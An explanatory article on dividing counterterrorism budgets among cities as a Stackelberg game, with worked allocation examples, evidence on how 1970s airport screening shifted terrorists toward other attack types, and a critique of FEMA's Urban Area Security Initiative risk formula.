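# Counterterrorism budgets as a Stackelberg game: dividing money among cities when attackers choose the target and the type of attack

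## The game: one budget, several cities and an attacker who moves second

A government that fears terrorist attacks has to divide a limited budget for guards, barriers, bomb squads and other security among its cities. Governments make similar choices about natural disasters, but stronger buildings do not change where an earthquake strikes, whereas terrorists can look at the defences and attack elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 for the US government, found that terrorists "analyze defenses" and "plan accordingly". Since those attacks, researchers in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation), economics and political science have studied this problem as a game.

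The defender is a government, which moves first by dividing its budget among the cities. The attacker, a terrorist or terrorist group, sees the division and then chooses a city and a type of attack, such as a bombing or a hijacking. This is a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. The order of moves fits counterterrorism fairly well because, as Powell (2009) points out in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, a state generally commits some or all of its resources before the attacker decides where to strike.

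In the simplest version, both sides know what every city is worth and how much safer a given sum makes it, and the attacker also knows how the defender has split the money. Zhuang and Bier (2007) make this assumption in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* and acknowledge that it is limiting. Other models give one side less information. In Bier (2005), *Choosing What to Protect*, the defender does not know which targets the attacker prefers. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, the defender knows better than the attacker which sites are weak, so heavy spending on a weak site protects it but may also reveal its weakness.

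### Why a fixed forecast misleads

The usual way to rank risks is to estimate them in advance. For terrorism, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula that defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage if it does. The method comes from the study of nuclear reactor accidents, where estimating the risk that a valve will fail doesn't change how often it fails.

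Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how ranking attacks by likelihood can mislead when attackers respond to the ranking. Suppose government experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the government will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they are too likely to fail, then carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker used it. Another attacker, unsure which attacks would work, might choose whichever one the experts rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a random one.

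Keeping the forecast secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker chooses between two ports, A and B. An attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6, and a successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. A forecaster expects the attacker to choose B and puts all the money there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work, and turns to A the four times in ten that it would not. Defending only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending both saves 576,000.

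These cases are invented, and the gap in the last one is under 7 percent, so they show that a fixed forecast can mislead but not how large the effect is in practice. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, distinguish strategic attackers, who respond to the defences, from non-strategic ones, who strike each city with a fixed probability whatever the defender does. A fixed forecast is the right tool against non-strategic attackers.

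### The basic model

The defender has a budget C and spends c_i in city i, so that the c_i add up to C. Each city has a target value v_i, the loss in money or lives if an attack there succeeds. For now, the attacker and the defender put the same value on each city, and there is only one type of attack. Spending in one city does not protect the others, as in the baseline case in Powell (2007), *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*.

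A success function turns spending into the probability that an attack succeeds. Shan and Zhuang, like several groups before them, use an exponential:

p(c_i) = exp(−λ c_i)

The parameter λ is the cost-effectiveness of defence. If λ is 0.05 per million dollars, each additional million removes about 5 percent of the remaining probability that an attack succeeds, and 13.9 million cuts that probability in half. Under this formula, an attack on a city with no spending is certain to succeed, and no finite sum makes a city perfectly safe.

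An attack on city i therefore causes an expected loss of v_i exp(−λ c_i). To solve the game one starts from the last move. The attacker, who wants to do as much damage as possible, looks at the split and picks the city where v_i exp(−λ c_i) is largest. This is the attacker's best response, the choice that gives a player the most in view of what the other has done. The defender can work it out in advance, and so chooses the split that makes the largest of these numbers as small as possible:

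minimise, over all splits of C, the maximum over i of v_i exp(−λ c_i)

Take two cities, A worth 100 and B worth 50, with a budget of 20 and λ = 0.05, all money in millions.

| Split (A, B) | Expected loss if A is the target | Expected loss if B is the target | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (even) | 60.7 | 30.3 | A |
| 13.3 and 6.7 (in proportion to value) | 51.3 | 35.8 | A |
| 20 and 0 (everything on A) | 36.8 | 50.0 | B |
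| 16.9 and 3.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 | either |

The last row is the best the defender can do. When the two losses differ, the attacker chooses the city with the larger loss. The defender can reduce that loss by moving a little money there from the other city, as long as the other city has money left. Once the losses are equal, moving money in either direction makes one city a better target than before.

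The meeting point is where 100 exp(−0.05 c_A) = 50 exp(−0.05 c_B). Taking logarithms shows that city A must receive ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9, more than city B. With a budget of 20, the remaining 6.1 is split equally, so A gets 16.9 and B gets 3.1. If the budget is below 13.9, the defender should give B nothing, because A would remain the better target even if it received the whole budget.

The same reasoning covers any number of cities. If the defender protects m of them, the common loss W is the geometric mean of their values times exp(−λC/m), and each protected city receives

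c_i = (ln v_i − ln W) / λ

A city worth less than W gets nothing. We drop such cities, recompute W for the rest, and repeat until every remaining city is worth at least W. Shan and Zhuang prove that the solution exists and is unique, and they use a similar procedure to divide a real federal budget among 47 US urban areas. They also prove that the split does not depend on the probability of an attack, although the expected loss rises in proportion to it.

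The defender equalises the expected loss, which leaves the probabilities of success far apart. An attack on A now succeeds 43 percent of the time, and one on B 86 percent. Residents of B might reasonably ask why, and the only reason in the model is that there is less to lose there.

The example also shows how a fixed forecast can lead to the wrong split. Suppose the defender's analysts put the probability of an attack on A at 80 percent and on B at 20 percent. To minimise the expected loss under those odds, the defender gives all 20 million to A, and the analysts expect a loss of 39.4. The attacker sees the split and strikes B, and the loss is 50. In this example, only a fifty-fifty forecast leads to the right split. Because losses fall exponentially with spending, another dollar cuts a city's loss by an amount proportional to that loss. When the odds are equal, the last dollar therefore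 has the same return in both cities exactly when their losses are equal.

### Whether it matters who moves first, and what happens in a tie

If the two sides moved at the same time, the defender would still choose 16.9 and 3.1, and the attacker would choose each city with probability one half. Neither could gain by changing, so these choices are an equilibrium, and the expected loss is again 42.9. As long as the two players value the cities alike, the defender neither gains nor loses by going first.

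Moving first can help the defender when the two sides value the cities differently. Suppose the defender still values A at 100 and B at 50, but the attacker values A at 50 and B at 100, perhaps because B, the smaller city, has a symbolic site. If both move at once, the defender spends 3.1 on A and 16.9 on B, the attacker strikes A one time in five, and the defender's expected loss is 34.3. If the defender moves first, it can use almost the same split but shift a few thousand dollars from B to A. B is then slightly the better target, so the attacker strikes it every time, and the defender loses only about 21.4.

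Zhuang and Bier prove that a defender who moves first does at least as well as one who moves at the same time as the attacker, provided that the attacker has a single best response. This is because the first mover can choose the split it would have chosen in the simultaneous game, and the attacker will respond in the same way. They conclude that a government should in general advertise its defences instead of hiding them. Bier also finds that the defender prefers a public allocation to a secret one, even in a model where the defender does not know what the attacker wants.

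The condition about a single best response matters because the best split tends to produce ties. In the last example, the exact split of 3.1 and 16.9 leaves the attacker indifferent, but the defender would lose 21.4 from an attack on B and 85.8 from an attack on A. A solution therefore needs a rule for ties. Under a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker picks the option that is best for the defender. This is reasonable because the defender can break the tie in its own favor with almost no added loss, as it did by shifting a few thousand dollars from B to A. Shan and Zhuang instead let the attacker choose among the tied cities with equal probability. Because they also give both players the same values, their rule affects where the attacks fall but not the size of the loss.

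Older mathematical work dealt mostly with simultaneous moves. In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Many of these games have only very complicated equilibria, in which both sides choose at random among many divisions of their forces. The sequential game in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, by contrast, always has a very simple equilibrium. Randomness returns when the defender has a few patrols to place instead of money to divide. In the security games that *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* describes, the defender commits to probabilities for where the patrols will go, and the attacker learns these probabilities but not where the patrols will be on the day.

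### When the attacker spends too

With an exponential success function the attacker chooses a target and nothing else. An attacker who can also decide how much effort to put into the attack calls for a different formula, usually a ratio. Zhuang and Bier illustrate their theory with

p = a / (10 (a + d + s))

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending and s is the security the target had to begin with. (They write c for this last quantity.) The probability rises with the attacker's share of the total, and the factor of 10 keeps it below one in ten. An undefended target is no longer lost for certain.

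Under this form, more defence can make the attacker try harder, which the exponential form rules out. Suppose s is 1, a success is worth 500 to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. With no defence, the attacker's best effort is 6.1. It rises with defensive spending to a peak of 12.5 when spending reaches 11.5, then declines until the attacker gives up at a spending level of 49. Even while effort is rising, defence lowers the chance of success, from 8.6 to 5 percent, but by less than it would if the attacker's effort stayed fixed. If a success is worth less than 40 to the attacker in this example, effort falls from the first dollar of defence.

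The exponential form suits questions about which city an attacker will choose when the means of attack are more or less given, and it has an explicit solution. The ratio form suits an attacker who can spread resources or hold them back. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) gives both sides a budget and several targets. In that model, a more general rule replaces equal losses, and the last dollar should have the same total effect at every target, counting the attacker's reaction. A defender who prepares for an attack on one target when the attacker may hit several suffers higher expected losses.

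### Attack types and the record of past attacks

Researchers need data on past attacks to estimate the quantities in this game. The main public source is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) maintains at the University of Maryland. According to START's *About GTD*, it covers more than 200,000 attacks around the world from 1970 through 2020, including more than 88,000 bombings, 19,000 assassinations and 11,000 kidnappings. For each attack, it lists the date, place, weapons, kind of target, casualties and, if known, the perpetrators.

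START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) sorts attacks by method. It has seven categories if we merge its two kinds of hostage taking and leave out attacks of unknown type.

| Attack type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Assassination | Killing specific, prominent people |
| Armed assault | Harming people directly with firearms, incendiaries or blades |
| Bombing/explosion | Damage from the blast of an explosive, excluding nuclear devices |
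| Facility/infrastructure attack | Damage to buildings, trains, pipelines and the like without explosives, including arson and sabotage |
| Hijacking | Taking control of an aircraft, boat, bus or other vehicle for a political end |
| Hostage taking | Seizing people to win concessions or cause disruption, either on the spot or by kidnapping |
| Unarmed assault | Harming people by any other means, including chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

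An attack can have up to three types, listed in a fixed order of priority. An assassination by bomb, for example, is listed first as an assassination.

The database also records whether each attack succeeded, but its definition of success differs from the model's. A bombing succeeds if the bomb goes off, even if it misses its intended target. A hijacking succeeds if the hijackers control the vehicle at any point. An assassination fails if it kills bystanders but misses its target. The share of successful attacks in the GTD is therefore a loose guide to p, the probability that an attack causes the full loss v.

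The database includes an attack only if the attackers at least set out to commit it, so it omits plots that the police break up at the planning stage and plots that the attackers drop because a target looks too well guarded. The records for 1993 went missing before START received them. START also warns that changes in how it gathered data explain part of the shifts in recorded attacks around 1998, 2008 and 2012. The series stops in 2020 because, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project lost its funding for data collection when it had gathered only part of the data on 2021. The database was still START's most-accessed dataset in 2025.

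Even a complete record of attacks could mislead a defender, because it reflects the choices that past attackers made. Brown and Cox construct a case in which 46 percent of 1,100 type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11 percent of 1,011 type B attacks. Elite attackers had carried out nearly all the A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded more often. Elite attackers succeeded in 91 percent of their B attacks, though they made only 11, and in 50 percent of their A attacks. Ordinary attackers succeeded in 10 percent of their B attacks and 5 percent of their A attacks. A defender who saw only the overall rates would naturally strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushed both groups towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

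## Airport screening in the 1970s: what attackers did when hijacking became harder

On January 5, 1973, US airlines had to start using electronic equipment to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons. Hijackers had taken or tried to take 124 US airliners in the previous five years. In 1973 there was one attempt. The rule took effect on a single date, covered the whole country and made one type of attack much harder, so researchers treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare behaviour before and after. A defender who divides money among attack types needs to know whether the hijackers gave up or switched to other types of attack.

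### The hijackings and the government's response

The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), counted only eight hijackings of US airliners from 1961 through 1967, before the surge. Most of the early hijackers wanted free transport to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. In 1969, 96 percent of hijackers tried to reach Cuba, but the share fell to 25 percent by 1972 as word came back of how Cuba treated them. Ransom became a motive instead. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen more people tried the same thing, and all failed.

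The government responded in steps. In September 1970, according to the National Academies, President Nixon ordered airlines to deploy surveillance equipment at airports. Air marshals, about 1,200 at their peak, rode on selected flights from late 1970. In February 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to screen all passengers by at least one of several methods, such as a metal detector or a behavioural profile. Universal searches began in January 1973. The following month, according to *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the FAA required police officers at all passenger checkpoints.

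### How many hijackings the measures prevented, and at what cost

Landes started from the economic theory of crime, in which a person weighs the gains from an offence against the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. He ran regressions on more than 60 quarters of data to test whether these risks affected the number of hijackings. About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no captures to count, so he filled the gaps with estimates. As a check, he also measured the number of days, and the number of flights, between one hijacking and the next. In both analyses, he found that hijackings became rarer when capture and prison became more likely and sentences became longer.

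Hijacking might also have been a craze that would have passed anyway. To test this, Landes added the number of foreign hijackings to his regressions as a measure of how strong the craze was. He estimates that the United States would have had 15 to 19 percent fewer hijackings from 1968 to 1972 if the craze had been half as strong, and 55 to 63 percent fewer if hijackers had faced an 80 percent chance of capture instead of the actual average of 45 percent.

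Landes then fitted his equations to the data up to the end of 1972 and projected them forward to the third quarter of 1976, holding the probability of capture at 81 percent, his figure for 1972. The projection came to between 52 and 71 hijackings. Only 11 took place, so on this estimate the measures of 1973 prevented between 41 and 60. (His conclusion puts the upper figure at 67, but 60 is the number that fits his quarterly rates and his costs.)

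Screening over the same period cost $270 million in 1974 dollars. Federal spending on air marshals and other guards fell, which brings the net cost to $194 million, or between $3.24 million and $4.74 million for each hijacking prevented. But the agreement with Cuba may have prevented some of those hijackings. If Landes attributes all of the increase in the risk of capture during a hijacking to that agreement, the cost per hijacking prevented by screening rises to between $4.74 million and $9.25 million. These figures exclude the time passengers spent in line. He calculates that screening, at about 26 cents a passenger, would pay for itself if being hijacked cost a passenger the equivalent of $76,718 to $219,221.

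Dugan and colleagues later used a larger set of 826 hijackings around the world up to 1985 to estimate how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. Their estimates imply that the measures of early 1973 cut the rate for flights leaving US airports by about 80 percent. The chance that an attempt on such a flight would succeed fell from 30 to 5 percent. In the game's terms, the defender's spending lowered the success probability, and attackers then made fewer attempts.

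They also found that successful hijackings close together in time raised the rate of new attempts, but clusters of attempts, counted whether or not they succeeded, did not. An earlier study by Robert Holden, which they review, estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two further attempts. Screening may therefore have reduced hijackings partly by leaving would-be hijackers fewer successes to copy, which makes a craze harder to distinguish from deterrence than Landes's test suggests.

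### What happened to other kinds of attack

Landes counted only hijackings, so if a group kidnapped a diplomat because it could no longer take a plane, he would have counted that as a hijacking prevented. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993) studied several types of attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism (attacks that involve more than one country).

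Their method combines two techniques. In a vector autoregression, the number of attacks of each type in a quarter depends on the numbers of all the types in earlier quarters. This allows for the possibility that a wave of kidnappings, say, tends to precede a lull in hijackings. An intervention is a switch that is 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards. With two attack types, hijackings h and other hostage-takings k, and a memory of one quarter, the equations are

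h(t) = a₁ + b₁₁ h(t−1) + b₁₂ k(t−1) + c₁ D(t) + error

k(t) = a₂ + b₂₁ h(t−1) + b₂₂ k(t−1) + c₂ D(t) + error

where D is the switch for metal detectors. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ give the immediate change in each type. The b coefficients carry that change into later quarters, so the long-run effect can be larger or smaller. Suppose c₁ is −6, b₁₁ is 0.4 and the other type has no influence. Hijackings then fall by 6 in the first quarter, by 8.4 in the second, and eventually by 10. If c₁ is negative and c₂ positive, the policy has pushed the two types in opposite directions, as one would expect if attackers treat them as substitutes.

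Enders and Sandler estimated the effects of six policies. The main results were these:

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors in airports (1973) | Hijackings, incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, hostage-taking behind barricades, assassinations |
| Stronger security at US embassies (1976 and 1985) | Hostage-taking behind barricades | Assassinations |
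| President Reagan's "get tough" laws (1984) and the raid on Libya (1986) | No lasting change | No lasting change |

The fall in incidents involving diplomats shows that protection against one kind of attack can also reduce another. Enders and Sandler call attack types that move together in this way complements.

The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an account of Enders's work there, describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to kidnappings and other hostage-taking, with the total number of incidents unchanged. A meta-analysis by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security and found a similar result. According to the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, it found that hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no statistically significant change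 in the two combined. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five studies used data from the same years, 1968 to 1988.

The harm from attacks can change even when their number does not. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. If so, a defender who measures expected loss, like the one in the game, could have been worse off had attackers replaced each hijacking with one kidnapping. The same concern applies to embassies, where better security led to fewer attacks on the grounds and more attacks on diplomats outside them.

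### Giving up, changing the method or changing the place

Someone who would have hijacked a plane in 1973 might have given up, used another method or struck in another country. In the basic game, the attacker must attack somewhere. Mathews and Lowenberg (2012), in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*, add a fixed cost of mounting an attack, so enough security at every target can deter the attacker from attacking at all. They cite the switch from hijackings to kidnappings as part of the "strong evidence" that terrorists respond to incentives. The two targets in their model can be read as either places or types of attack.

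The effect of the metal detectors is hard to isolate because the detectors, the agreement with Cuba and the police at checkpoints all arrived within about a month. Dugan and colleagues count six policy changes in about two and a half years, and they treat these three as one policy because quarterly data can't separate them. Landes partly gets around this problem by showing that only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba by 1972, so the agreement could not have directly affected most of the others.

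Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, and argued that governments have reasons to go back on them. Dugan and colleagues, however, found that hijackings to Cuba became about a third less frequent after Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970. These findings are compatible if deterrence depends on whether the country where hijackers want to land will punish them.

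Dugan and colleagues separated the 123 hijackings in their data with terrorist motives from the rest and concluded that the measures of 1973 reduced only the non-terrorist hijackings. Their estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The estimated rate of terrorist hijackings fell by nearly half, which just misses their threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. A better reason for caution is that only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, and nearly all the hijackers Landes studied wanted a flight or a ransom. The large fall he measured is therefore weak evidence about terrorists.

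Hijackers' motives also weaken the case for a one-for-one switch. The series that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler plot counts the diversion of a US domestic flight to Cuba as transnational terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, including asylum. A person seeking asylum in Cuba who could no longer get a gun on a plane had little reason to kidnap an ambassador instead. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore have come from people who gave up, and some of the rise in kidnappings from groups that had never hijacked a plane, but the totals would still look like substitution. Groups seeking ransom, the release of prisoners or publicity more plausibly switched, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that hijackings and other hostage-takings can yield all of these.

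Evidence that the hijackers moved to airports abroad is weak. Landes tested whether the risk of capture and punishment in the United States affected foreign hijackings and found no significant effect. He meant this as a test of the craze theory, but it also counts against the idea that many hijackers went elsewhere. Foreign hijackings fell from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 in the next four years or so. Neither result is conclusive, because other countries were also installing metal detectors, so hijackers looking for less secure airports abroad would have found fewer.

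Attacks on other targets may have moved more easily. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found that spending to secure US embassies put diplomats from other countries at somewhat greater risk. Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008), in *The Challenge of Terrorism*, argue that tighter security in rich countries leads terrorists to attack those countries' people and property abroad. They also acknowledge that all of these estimates are difficult because nobody can observe how much terrorism there would have been without the security measures.

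The effect of screening on hijackings themselves weakened over time. Dugan and colleagues count two hijackings from US airports in 1973, but 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler attribute the return of hijackings from 1978 to 1981 to attackers who learned to get past metal detectors with plastic guns or bottles of liquid they said was flammable. The basic model holds λ, the cost-effectiveness of defence, constant. Over several years λ can fall as attackers adapt, and a defender who does not update the equipment loses some of the protection it bought.

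The most direct challenge to the idea that attacks always move elsewhere comes from a criminology paper, *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015). Hsu and Apel used the GTD to follow terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the metal detectors arrived, which excluded asylum seekers and groups with no history of such attacks. Among the groups they followed, some alternative methods, targets and weapons became more common after 1973 and others became less common. Criminologists call these decreases a diffusion of benefits, because protecting one place also reduces crime at places that received no protection. Studies of ordinary crime have often found the same effect. Hsu and Apel argue that whether attackers switch depends on the features of the attack that has become harder.

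## The Urban Area Security Initiative: how the United States divides the money in practice

Since 2003 the US government has divided counterterrorism money among its cities through the Urban Area Security Initiative (UASI). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the programme through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and cities use the grants to prevent attacks, protect likely targets and prepare to respond. Researchers can compare the actual division of money with the one a model recommends.

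The first round, in spring 2003, split about $96 million among New York, Washington, Los Angeles, Seattle, Chicago, San Francisco and Houston. New York received the most, about $25 million, and Houston the least, about $9 million. By 2010 the program covered 64 urban areas, but in 2011, after Congress reduced the budget, DHS cut the number to 31. According to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2025), 44 areas were to share $553.5 million in 2025. For 2026, DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) lists the same 44 areas and a total of $584.25 million.

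| Urban area | Announced for 2025 ($ million) | Announced for 2026 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 92.2 | 142.5 | +55% |
| Los Angeles | 38.7 | 34.0 | −12% |
| Chicago | 33.5 | 31.0 | −7% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 32.5 | 28.7 | −11% |
| Houston | 26.2 | 23.3 | −11% |
| Washington | 25.3 | 32.2 | +27% |
| Newark and Jersey City | 13.9 | 32.1 | +131% |
| Milwaukee (the smallest grant) | 3.1 | 2.7 | −13% |
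| All 44 areas | 553.5 | 584.3 | +6% |

New York, Washington and the Newark area were the only urban areas to gain funding in 2026. The other 41 lost between 5 and 17 percent of theirs, even though the total rose. New York's share grew from 17 to 24 percent.

A UASI grant differs from the spending c_i in the basic model. It comes on top of what a city spends on its own police, and DHS forbids cities to use it to replace regular police positions. The money goes first to the state government, which in 2025 had to pass at least 80 percent on to local governments, and cities have three years to spend it. They may spend it on planning, training, exercises, staff time and equipment, but not on guns or ammunition. Some of these purchases make an attack less likely to succeed, while others, such as decontamination equipment, reduce the harm after an attack. The model can accommodate both because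 both lower the expected loss. DHS also requires that, where possible, cities be able to send what they buy to help elsewhere in an emergency. This rule fits the basic model less easily, because the model assumes that spending in one city does nothing for the others.

### What the law asks for

The Homeland Security Act of 2002, as amended, requires FEMA to consider each area's "relative threat, vulnerability, and consequences from acts of terrorism". In doing so, FEMA must take into account factors including population, population density, past attacks and threats, critical infrastructure, and whether the area has an international border or a coastline. It must also consider how effective each city's proposed use of the money is likely to be.

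FEMA considers risk and effectiveness at different stages. It first assesses the 100 most populous metropolitan areas, decides which are at high risk, and publishes a grant amount for each of those. The cities then submit their projects through their states. FEMA reviews the projects for effectiveness and can put part of a grant on hold until a city revises its plans, but better projects do not increase the announced amount.

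### From data to a score

FEMA scores each area on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and multiplies the three. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2023 SHSP/UASI Risk Methodology Updates* sets out the ingredients. (SHSP is the companion programme for states.)

| Component | Data and weights within the component |
|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorism 80%, transnational organised crime 10%, cybersecurity 10% |
| Vulnerability | Infrastructure that terrorists are likely to target 25%, special events 15%, border crossings 12%, daily visitors 10%, visitors relative to residents 10%, land border 6%, international waters 6%, isolation from the rest of the country 6%, dependence on a few industries 5%, community resilience 5% |
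| Consequence | Population density 40%, economic output 25%, total population 20%, nationally important infrastructure 10%, military personnel 5% |

The threat value stands for the intent and capability of all the country's adversaries to attack that area, and the terrorism part rests on intelligence assessments. For the other two components, FEMA adds a baseline, a minimum that every area receives whatever its data show. The baseline makes up 40 percent of the vulnerability score and 1 percent of the consequence score. If each component runs from 0 to 100, the calculation is

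V = 40 + 0.6 × (weighted average of the vulnerability data)

C = 1 + 0.99 × (weighted average of the consequence data)

risk = T × V × C

FEMA then rescales the results so that the area at highest risk scores 100. A score of 50 means half the risk of the top area, and if risk doubled everywhere, the scores would not change.

In an invented example, city A has a threat value of 80, and its data average 70 for vulnerability and 90 for consequence. The figures for city B are 60, 50 and 20. With the baselines, vulnerability is 82 in A and 70 in B, and consequence is 90.1 in A and 20.8 in B. The products of the three values are about 591,000 and 87,000, so if A is the top city, it scores 100 and B scores 14.8. Without the baselines B would score 11.9, so they narrow the gap slightly.

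FEMA also gives threat, vulnerability and consequence weights of 25, 25 and 50 percent. Because the score is a product of the three, multiplying each component by its weight would shrink every city's score by the same factor, and the rescaling would cancel the change. The weights can matter only if they act as exponents or determine how widely each component can vary. In the 2022 version, threat and vulnerability could each range from 50 to 100 and consequence from 0 to 100, so the widths of the ranges matched the 25/25/50 split.

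For 2023 FEMA replaced those limits with the baselines. Vulnerability can now differ between two cities by a factor of 2.5 at most, while consequence can differ by a factor of 100. FEMA calls this a "consequence-focused model". Measures of size, namely density, population and economic output, account for 85 percent of the consequence data.

FEMA reviews the data every year, and the 2023 weights may no longer be in use. In its notice for 2026, DHS keeps the same three components and describes them in similar terms. But according to Courthouse News' *DHS unlawfully favored certain states in counterterrorism grant awards* (2025), the department gave more weight to transnational organised crime and less to population density in September 2025, and a court later overturned the resulting reallocation.

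The swings in the announced grants also suggest more than routine updating. New York's density, population and output hardly change from year to year, yet its grant rose by 55 percent. A new threat assessment, new weights or a decision outside the formula could explain the increase. FEMA says the scores inform its decisions, and DHS sets the final amounts.

### Where the formula departs from the game

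FEMA sets a threat value for each city before dividing the money, without estimating how the threat to Houston would change if New York became better defended. This is the fixed forecast that Brown and Cox warned about. FEMA uses new intelligence each year, so if terrorists changed their plans, the threat values of their new targets could rise. But that would happen only after a delay, and only if the intelligence agencies noticed the change.

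FEMA's scoring also leaves out existing defences. FEMA defines vulnerability as the probability of a successful attack, but unlike p in the model, its vulnerability score does not fall as the defender spends. None of the ten kinds of vulnerability data counts guards, cameras, barriers or earlier grants, so twenty years of UASI money would leave a city's score unchanged. FEMA's two additions for 2023, community resilience and dependence on a few industries, describe how well a place recovers after an attack, so they belong with the size of the loss rather than with vulnerability.

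FEMA's score also takes no account of the size of the budget or of λ, the cost-effectiveness of defence, though both affect the split in the game. If grants to the two invented cities were proportional to their scores, B would get 13 percent of any budget. Suppose instead that an attacker chooses between the cities, V is the chance of success before any grant, C is the damage, and λ is 0.05 per million dollars. A is then about 5.1 times as attractive as B, so the first ln 5.1 / 0.05, or about $32.5 million, should go to A. With a budget of $20 million, B should get nothing, whereas its proportional share would be $2.6 million. With $100 million, B should get $33.8 million, more than two and a half times its proportional share.

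Neither the law nor the formula classifies threats by attack type as the GTD does. The law requires FEMA to consider biological, chemical, cyber, explosive, incendiary, nuclear and radiological threats, suicide bombers, and any other type that FEMA's administrator finds relevant. Most of these are weapons, whereas the GTD classifies attacks by method, so an incendiary attack could count in the GTD as an armed assault or as an attack on a facility. The GTD has no separate category for cyberattacks, and the law's list does not name assassination, hijacking, hostage taking or shootings. The administrator can add them, but FEMA still gives each city a single threat value. A researcher would have to infer how UASI money divides among attack types from what the cities buy.

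### The critics and FEMA's replies

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that DHS gave every state and urban area the same vulnerability score, 1.0. The score was a multiplier, so only threat and consequence affected the ranking. DHS had reasoned that, in an open country, terrorists could strike successfully almost anywhere. GAO found the method reasonable overall but recommended a measure of vulnerability that varied from place to place. DHS agreed, and FEMA later introduced the kind of vulnerability score it uses now.

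When GAO reviewed the formula again in 2018, it found that FEMA had not fully documented its reasons for the weights it chose, tested how much changes in the weights would affect the scores, or had outside experts review the method. DHS accepted the recommendations on all three points. The missing test also matters for the game, because if small changes in the weights reorder the cities, the scores are a poor estimate of how a well-informed attacker would rank them.

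Other critics have accused DHS and Congress of pork-barrel spending, which means directing public money to particular places for political gain. The charge fits the state programme better than UASI, because the state programme guarantees every state a minimum grant. In 2026 the minimum for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico is $4,362,750, and 38 of these 52 recipients receive exactly that amount. Wyoming's grant is about $7.50 per resident, while California's larger grant is about $1.30 per resident. The law requires the minimum, so FEMA could not remove it by improving the formula.

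UASI guarantees no city a minimum, but its allocations have still been disputed. In 2006 DHS cut New York's grant by about 40 percent, and a departmental worksheet turned out to list no national monuments or icons in the city. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, argued that New York had already received far more than any other city. The game gives his argument some support, because each extra dollar in one city has less effect than the last, but the formula did not account for past spending and still does not.

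In 2012 Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma published a report on waste in the programme. One example was a conference in San Diego where UASI money paid for first responders to attend and the organisers staged a mock zombie attack. DHS rejected his view and defended the grants as an investment in the abilities of local emergency services. Coburn's examples show money spent badly within cities, which could happen even if the money were divided perfectly among them.

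FEMA has also made a commitment to existing recipients that has little to do with risk. When it introduced the 2023 formula, it expected more metropolitan areas to qualify and promised that it would "not significantly diminish funds" for those that already relied on the programme. With a fixed budget, it could not fully keep that promise and also move money to new areas as the risks changed. The basic game does not include a commitment to previous recipients.

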